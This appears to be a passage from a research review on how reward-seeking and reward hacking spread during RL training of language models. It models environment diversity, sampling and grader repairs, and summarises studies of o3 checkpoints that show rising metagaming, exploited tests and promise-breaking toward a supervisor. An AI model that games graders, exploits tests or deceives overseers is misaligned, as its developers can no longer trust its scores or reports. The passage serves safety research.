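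A gap of 0.5 is also far larger than most of the gaps in this report. If the local skill starts at 0.98, leaving a gap of 0.02, and training continues to a success rate of 99.9 per cent, the critical diversity for a 1 per cent start rises only from 202 to 430. The rise is small because a nearly perfect local skill also improves slowly, but training takes about 17 times as many episodes.

Adding environments doesn't make up for having too few episodes either. In the original example, training on 202 environments takes roughly 120 times as many total episodes as training on one. If a developer instead spread the single environment's episodes over all 202, reward-seeking would still end at about 1.1 per cent. Although the local skills would hardly have improved, the reasoning would have had too little training to spread.

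The author also simulated up to 10,000 environments with different starting skills and learnabilities, where transfer between two environments weakened with the distance between them. Reward-seeking still became more common with more environments, provided it raised reward on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The author rescaled the distances to keep the critical diversity within a manageable range, so the absolute numbers from these simulations have little meaning.

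### What the model leaves out

The worked example assumes that local skills don't transfer at all, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. If they transferred half as well as the reasoning (c = 0.05), K could never exceed 2, and reward-seeking could not win from a 1 per cent start, however many environments there were. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic probably generalises well too, and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of checking one's work or reading instructions carefully. RL on varied tasks should strengthen these habits, but they fit neither of the post's two categories, reward-seeking and local skill.

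Another objection is that the model leaves out how hard skills are to learn. If one general skill can replace hundreds of local ones, training might settle on it no matter how rare it was at the start. But if reward-seeking helps only agents that already have the local skills, it may not be worth learning. For example, an agent that can't write a function gains little from knowing that the tests check only positive numbers.

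The author expects reward-seeking to win more easily if local practice also improves the reward-seeking episodes. That seems right if the reasoning loses little reward, as in the earlier length-penalty example. But where the grader is sound and the reasoning gains nothing, even a small loss of reward counts against it.

How quickly a model gets better at seeking reward is also uncertain. Thinking about reward might lead it to try more strategies, but one commenter suspects that narrower motives bring the best strategies to mind more readily. A coding agent, for example, may benefit more from wanting the tests to pass than from wanting a high score in general.

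### Gaps that cancel

Reward-seeking can lower reward in some environments, for instance when the model wrongly guesses what the grader checks. If the gap is +0.02 in 60 per cent of environments and −0.02 in the other 40 per cent, the average gap is only +0.004.

Suppose the gaps vary randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. Over N environments, their sum grows as Nμ, while its random variation grows as τ√N. The mean outweighs the variation when

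$$N > \left(\frac{\tau}{\mu}\right)^2$$

With μ = 0.002 and τ = 0.02, this takes 100 environments. The total would be negative more than a third of the time with ten environments, and almost never with 1,800. Adding environments therefore makes a small average advantage more likely to determine the direction of training.

Transfer can even spread the habit of thinking about the grader to environments where it lowers the reward. With 202 environments, c = 0.1 and an average gap of 0.002, the other 201 environments contribute a push of 0.04, enough to overcome a local gap of −0.02. But the model might instead learn to think about the grader only where doing so raises the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, one that may be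 absent on other tasks.

### Signs of transfer in trained models

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints (saved versions) from o3's RL run, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference between the two copies' code shows whether the model follows the grader's preference or the user's.

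Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often as RL progressed. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The same method affected honesty. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise to its supervisor in 87 per cent of attempts when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

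The preferences were invented, so the model can't have learned them as a local skill during RL. This makes the results good evidence that a tendency to follow the grader can carry over to new situations. Højmark and colleagues expect more RL to strengthen this tendency, since tracking the grader scores well in many environments. But they followed a single run over time, so they can't separate the effect of more varied environments from that of more episodes.

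*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend in a much simpler test, where a hint about what earns reward conflicts with a direct instruction. A checkpoint from late in RL followed the hint more often than an earlier one or the released o3. It didn't follow the hint when the field was labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying whatever the prompt suggested. A comment under the post adds that reasoning about reward also increased on other alignment and capability evaluations.

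Models trained to cheat provide more direct evidence of transfer. Redwood Research trained a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to exploit its tests. Højmark and colleagues found that this model's choice of coding style shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 that Redwood also trained to cheat shifted far less, according to the shorter account in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). That fits Redwood's view that this model had internalised cheating less.

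Ordinary skills also transfer between tasks. In RL experiments with simulated control tasks, *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) increased the number of training variants from 1 to 1,000. The shortfall on new tasks fell from about 0.95 to 0.5 on the paper's scale, and the performance lost on the original tasks after learning new ones fell from about 0.8 to almost nothing. If language models behave similarly, c rises with the number of environments. That would help reward-seeking spread, but it would also strengthen the skills that compete with it.

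*Physics of RL* proposes an experiment that would run RL on subsets of a fixed collection of environments and test whether reward-seeking can start from a smaller share and still come to dominate when the subset is larger. The experiment would also measure whether skill at reasoning about reward transfers better than local skills do. No published experiment appears to have done this yet. Geodesic later modeled a single task and listed training on several tasks as an open extension.

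### How many environments developers use

In one of the few public counts, DeepSeek reports that for *DeepSeek-V3.2* it generated over 1,800 distinct environments and 85,000 prompts for agent tasks. In the worked example, that would be enough for reward-seeking to win if it started with a 1 per cent share, but not with 0.1 per cent. A habit that grew in one of DeepSeek's specialist models could reach the final model only by imitation. But the final RL stage mixed different kinds of task, which is closer to the parallel training *Physics of RL* assumes.

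Xiaomi says it scaled up RL for *MiMo-V2.6* in three ways, one of which was to use more varied environments. The model works in these environments through several harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), and Xiaomi says that varying both task and harness improves generalisation. This variety could be measured by the five kinds of task, the 25 sources or the 47,040 prompts mentioned earlier, and the worked example gives very different results depending on which number is used.

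The number of environments that count as separate depends on how skills transfer between them. *TRON* (2026) provides 520 environments for training models to reason about images, grouped into five by the ability they require. Training on one group transferred better to tasks that needed the same ability than to tasks that looked similar. If both local skills and reward-seeking reasoning transferred fully within each group, the 520 environments would count as five in the worked example.

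Environments that need unrelated skills can also share a grader. DeepSeek scores reasoning and agent tasks with fixed rules, but it scores general tasks with a model that follows a separate rubric for each prompt. Guessing what these rubrics contain could raise the reward on all general tasks, whatever their subject.

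## What slows the accumulation, in theory and in long training runs

A grader that scores many kinds of task can reward the same habit throughout a training run. Many runs have no KL penalty to hold the habit back, but it may still spread slowly or stop spreading. This can happen because the model never produces the habit, because it already consistently produces a different behavior, or because the reward gap closes before the run ends.

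### Behaviours the model never tries

RL can reinforce a behaviour only if it occurs in an episode. If a behaviour has probability p per episode, N episodes contain Np examples on average, and the chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−Np). The table assumes 5 million episodes, roughly the size of R1-Zero's run, and a constant p. The last column uses the earlier noise formula with σ = 0.5.

| Probability per episode | Expected examples | Chance of at least one | Smallest gap that stands out from luck |
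|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 500 | Almost 100% | 0.022 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 99% | 0.22 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 5% | 2.2 |

A gap of 2.2 is impossible if rewards run from 0 to 1. At p = 10⁻⁸, the behaviour would appear on average once in 100 million episodes, so it would most likely never appear in a run. If one success did occur and added 0.01 to the behaviour's log-odds, its probability would rise only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁸.

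However, p can rise before the model has ever shown the whole behaviour. Suppose a model opens the test file in one episode in 10,000 and, after opening it, writes code for the expected answers one time in 10,000. The probability of both is 10⁻⁸. If RL then makes opening test files routine because it helps with debugging, that probability rises to nearly 10⁻⁴, enough for about 500 examples in a run of the same size.

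Some sampling settings can make the limit absolute. Xiaomi trained *MiMo-V2.6* with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely next tokens, up to a set total probability, and discards the rest. If a shortcut depends on a discarded token, the model can't reach it that way, however many episodes it runs.

Experiments with chess suggest that RL can strengthen even quite rare behaviour. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent and reinforced some wrong moves. The models became better at solving puzzles in one attempt, but for the larger models the share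 solved within 16 attempts hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. A chess position allows only a few dozen moves, though, so a model is much more likely to try a rare move by chance than a rare plan that takes hundreds of steps of coding.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a rare shortcut can take over during training on programming tasks. In one of their two sets of tasks, the prompts showed a few example tests, and code that passed only those tests still got the full reward. At first, most code that did so was just wrong, and clear cases of writing in the expected answers were much rarer, but those cases eventually dominated training. More attempts per prompt could also make reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the grading) dominant sooner, which fits the idea that a larger sample finds a rare exploit earlier. The starting rate alone did not reliably predict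 how soon hacking would take over, as some models that hacked more often before RL took much longer to reach hacking in half their episodes.

A behaviour that appears in a few per cent of episodes is far above the sampling limit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen3-8B exploited the tests at a rate of 3 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 17 per cent after RL. Both rates come from HumanEval, whose programming problems are separate from the training tasks, so the behaviour had carried over to new tasks.

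### Falling variety

A model's answers usually become less varied during RL. The standard measure is entropy, averaged over the tokens the model writes. Cui and colleagues proposed a simple relation between entropy H and performance R in 2025, which *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The quantity e^H is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. If H falls from 0.69 to 0, the number falls from two to one. Performance therefore rises in a straight line as the choices narrow, and reaches its ceiling, b − a, when the model has no choice left.

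The link between entropy and performance doesn't seem to be universal. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that it depended heavily on the task, and that entropy was an unreliable guide on most benchmarks. Average entropy can also hide the few choices that matter. *R^3* (2026) describes research on "forking tokens", a small set of uncertain tokens that strongly affect which line of reasoning a model follows. Entropy could be near zero on almost every token but still high at the point that determines whether the model opens the test file.

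*Revisiting Entropy* traces most of the decline in entropy to tokens with a positive advantage. Its formulas predicted single training steps poorly, but changes over longer intervals look more regular. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints from 11 runs. Its approximation predicted the direction of the change in 42 of 44 cases, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7 per cent.

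A small reward gap has a slower effect if falling variety makes the favoured behaviour rarer. Under the policy-gradient rule, the push on a behaviour is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's share. If honest methods crowd out a shortcut and its share drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the push on it falls to about a tenth. If the shortcut crowds out honest methods early in training, the push on them shrinks in the same way.

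Newer training methods are designed to preserve variety. DAPO introduced clip-higher, which lets a token's probability rise further in one update before the token stops contributing. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives typical limits of 0.28 for increases and 0.2 for decreases. With a limit of 0.28, the probability of a single decisive token could go from 0.1 per cent to over 50 per cent in 26 increases, compared with 35 at a limit of 0.2. ScaleRL goes further, with a loss that lets tokens keep contributing beyond the limit but caps their weight.

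KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, penalises the few tokens that reduce entropy most. With the settings in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, these are 0.02 per cent of tokens, or two in an episode of 10,000. The penalty measures distance from the version of the model that generated the episode, so it slows each change but, unlike a KL penalty tied to the starting model, does not limit the total change. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) introduces Entrocraft, which discards selected episodes so that entropy follows a curve chosen in advance. The paper reports that performance keeps improving with more data where other methods level off.

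These methods give the model more time to discover good solutions, but they also keep rare shortcuts available. A developer who prevents variety from collapsing therefore removes one of the factors that slow the accumulation of a small reward gap's effect.

### What a plateau in reward leaves open

The S-curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to pass rate against RL compute has a ceiling, A, and an exponent, B, that sets how quickly the pass rate approaches A. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the possible gain takes 81 times as much compute if B = 1 and nine times as much if B = 2, which is about the value they measured for ScaleRL. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

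Shen and colleagues point out that a fitted ceiling is unreliable unless the run is long enough to reach the plateau. Most of their runs covered only the rising part, where each tenfold increase in compute yields roughly the same gain. The *MiMo-V2.6* runs also offer little evidence of a ceiling. The smaller Flash version went from 48.7 to 65.7 on DeepSWE, and the scores of both versions rose steadily with spending.

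When the average reward levels off, behaviours with nearly equal reward can still replace one another. If a habit with a gap of 0.002 went from almost no episodes to almost all of them, the reward curve would look flat throughout, because the average would rise by just 0.002, a tenth of the error margin on ScaleRL's ceiling.

Whether training keeps favouring the habit depends on why the curve is flat. A pass rate of 0.61 could mean that the model always solves 61 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. Almost every group would then have equal rewards, so the gap would have almost no effect. The same pass rate could also mean that the model solves each problem 61 per cent of the time. Almost every group would then have mixed results, and the gap would keep its full effect for as long as training continued. Real runs lie somewhere in between, and the average pass rate isn't enough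 to tell where.

ScaleRL also permanently drops any problem once the model passes it at least 90 per cent of the time. This raised the performance ceiling, and it stops small reward gaps from affecting training on problems the model has mastered. But if a problem has a faulty test, the model may reach 90 per cent through a shortcut. Dropping the problem then stops it from reinforcing the shortcut further but doesn't reverse what the model has learned.

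In a related result, Khatri and colleagues found that in runs with small batches, the pass rate on problems held out from the training data kept improving while scores on other benchmarks stagnated. One measure of performance can therefore miss changes that another shows, so tracking reward-seeking would require separate measurements.

### When the gap closes

If a shortcut gets more reward than honest work because the task is difficult, the gap shrinks as the model gets better at honest work. For example, the copied fix's lead of 0.8 would fall to 0.1 if honest attempts succeeded 90 per cent of the time. Tests of finished models in the text-based games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) fit this pattern, since most of the five models tested cheated more as the tasks got harder.

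Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that including easier problems in training could reduce hacking, whether or not a monitor was penalising it. Deng and colleagues found that training on easy problems first and hard ones later made hacking dominant sooner than many other orders did. They suggest that honest successes are rare when the hard problems are grouped together, so little besides the shortcut gets rewarded.

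More skill doesn't help when a faulty test rejects correct solutions, so the developer has to repair the test or remove the task. The next table compares a gap that lasts for 10,000 updates with one the developer repairs after 1,000. It uses the two-behaviour model with Δ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, and assumes the gap is zero after the repair.

| Starting share | Growth rule | Final share, gap repaired after a tenth | Final share, gap never repaired |
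|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Replicator | 6.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | Policy gradient | 1.02% | 1.24% |
| 10% | Replicator | 45% | Nearly 100% |
| 10% | Policy gradient | 12% | 81% |

An early repair makes a large difference except where the behaviour would have stayed rare anyway. Under the replicator rule, a tenth of the run is enough to raise a 1 per cent share almost sevenfold. The repair removes the pressure towards the behaviour but does not reverse the growth that has already occurred.

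The effect of correcting the test depends on what the model has learned. In the rounding example, code that always returns 2 for an input of 2.5 would fail the corrected test, so training would start to discourage it. A general habit of reading the test file and matching whatever it contains would still pass, but it would now earn the same reward as an honest solution. If a shortcut had reached 99.9 per cent of attempts before the correction, honest solutions would appear only once in a thousand attempts. Under the policy-gradient rule, they would recover as slowly at first as any other rare behaviour grows.

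Developers can repair only the flaws they find. Xiaomi used its audits to repair the environments during its run, but Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic report that loopholes had begun to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them. A more capable model can also open new gaps while developers are still fixing earlier ones.

Repairs seem to work where developers make them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested already trained agents before and after tightening the environments, for example by separating the agent from the grading software and restricting its access to files. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent of attempts, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent. If a similar repair during training reduced the reward gap by the same proportion, a gap of 0.02 would become about 0.0025. Under either growth rule, the same shift would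 take about eight times as many updates.

### Reasoning about reward during o3's training

The best public record of how a model's disposition changes during a large run concerns OpenAI's o3 and appears in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI. They studied part of the RL that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. OpenAI and Apollo first examined the same run in 2025, and Højmark and colleagues later used checkpoints from it.

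Schoen and Nitishinskaya tested checkpoints from different points in the run on two sets of evaluations. One tested alignment, for instance by giving the model a reason to falsify records, and the other tested capabilities with hard engineering tasks. An automated monitor read the chain of thought and recorded how often the model discussed oversight, grading or reward outside the task's story. The researchers call such reasoning "metagaming".

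On the alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. OpenAI hadn't trained the model on alignment environments during this run. The share remained at zero on the capability evaluations, so the model hadn't started to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both sets. The model more often reasoned about reward and searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there.

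Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming. In one scenario, where the model had to decide whether to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed fairly constant. The model also didn't become much better at telling evaluations from real use when asked directly, so it may just have become more inclined to think about testing.

In another comparison, the model learned before answering questions that a high score would block its deployment or, in a second version, that a low score would. The model's mentions of being evaluated increased during training only in the first version, where it had a reason to underperform.

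In many of the alignment evaluations, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same, but successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low. A model might think about the grader to work out what an unclear task requires, then do the task honestly. It is unclear from the increase in metagaming whether faulty graders contributed to it.

The size of any reward gap also can't be determined from the run. An increase from 2 to 20.6 per cent is a rise of about 2.5 in log-odds. With η = 0.1, a gap of 0.02 would produce this rise in about 1,300 updates under the replicator rule, and a gap of 0.002 in about 13,000. Under the policy-gradient rule, the same 0.02 gap would take about 25,000 updates. Carry-over from another useful habit could produce the same rise with no gap. OpenAI hasn't published the rewards of episodes with and without metagaming, or run the same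 training with the gap removed. The model's skills, the number of updates and perhaps the tasks changed together during the run.

Højmark and colleagues avoid one weakness of this evidence because they measured what the model did after they changed its beliefs about the grader. But their results also come from a single run. Across four checkpoints, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose clearly in short Python tasks and in the promise-breaking scenario. The increase was smaller and uncertain in two other coding evaluations. They considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the invented documents better, or recall them more often because they reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explanation was adequate.

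They also cite evidence from Anthropic that comes closer to showing a gap. During training, Claude Fable 5's internal representations of more and less exploitable environments grew further apart, and the model reasoned more about graders without putting that reasoning into words. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This suggests that thinking about the grader earned the model extra reward, though the intervention could also have disrupted other useful reasoning.

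Later training can change the behaviour that a long RL run produces. Between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent in the log-falsification scenario, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent, and in the scenario where high scores would block deployment, it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the large drop in metagaming means the model had better reasons for its behaviour or had stopped writing down the old ones.

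### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Controlled experiments on reward hacking have involved small models and large reward gaps. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs across 33 set-ups, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. They varied the model's size, the order of the tasks, the learning rate and the number of attempts per prompt. The runs averaged about 59,000 episodes, roughly 1 per cent of R1-Zero's 5.3 million.

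In these tasks, code earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed either the real tests or the loophole's weaker check. If honest code passed a third of the time, a reliable exploit would earn 2 more points per episode. That is 57 per cent of the maximum reward, nearly thirty times the gap of 0.02 in the rounding example.

Hacking grew regularly enough for Deng and colleagues to predict it. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast when hacking would become dominant in eight new set-ups with the larger one. The median forecast was off by 11.3 per cent on average. They then used the simulator to choose task orders that should delay hacking. In real training with these orders, hacking became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average than with the four ordinary orders they compared. Repeated runs of the same set-up still varied, so comparing a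 single pair of runs could be misleading about the effect of a change.

Khatri and colleagues changed episode length in an otherwise similar set-up. Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed progress at first but led to a higher performance ceiling. They measured only how many problems the model solved, not whether it took shortcuts or sought reward. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured these habits while varying only episode length, or only the size of a small reward gap.
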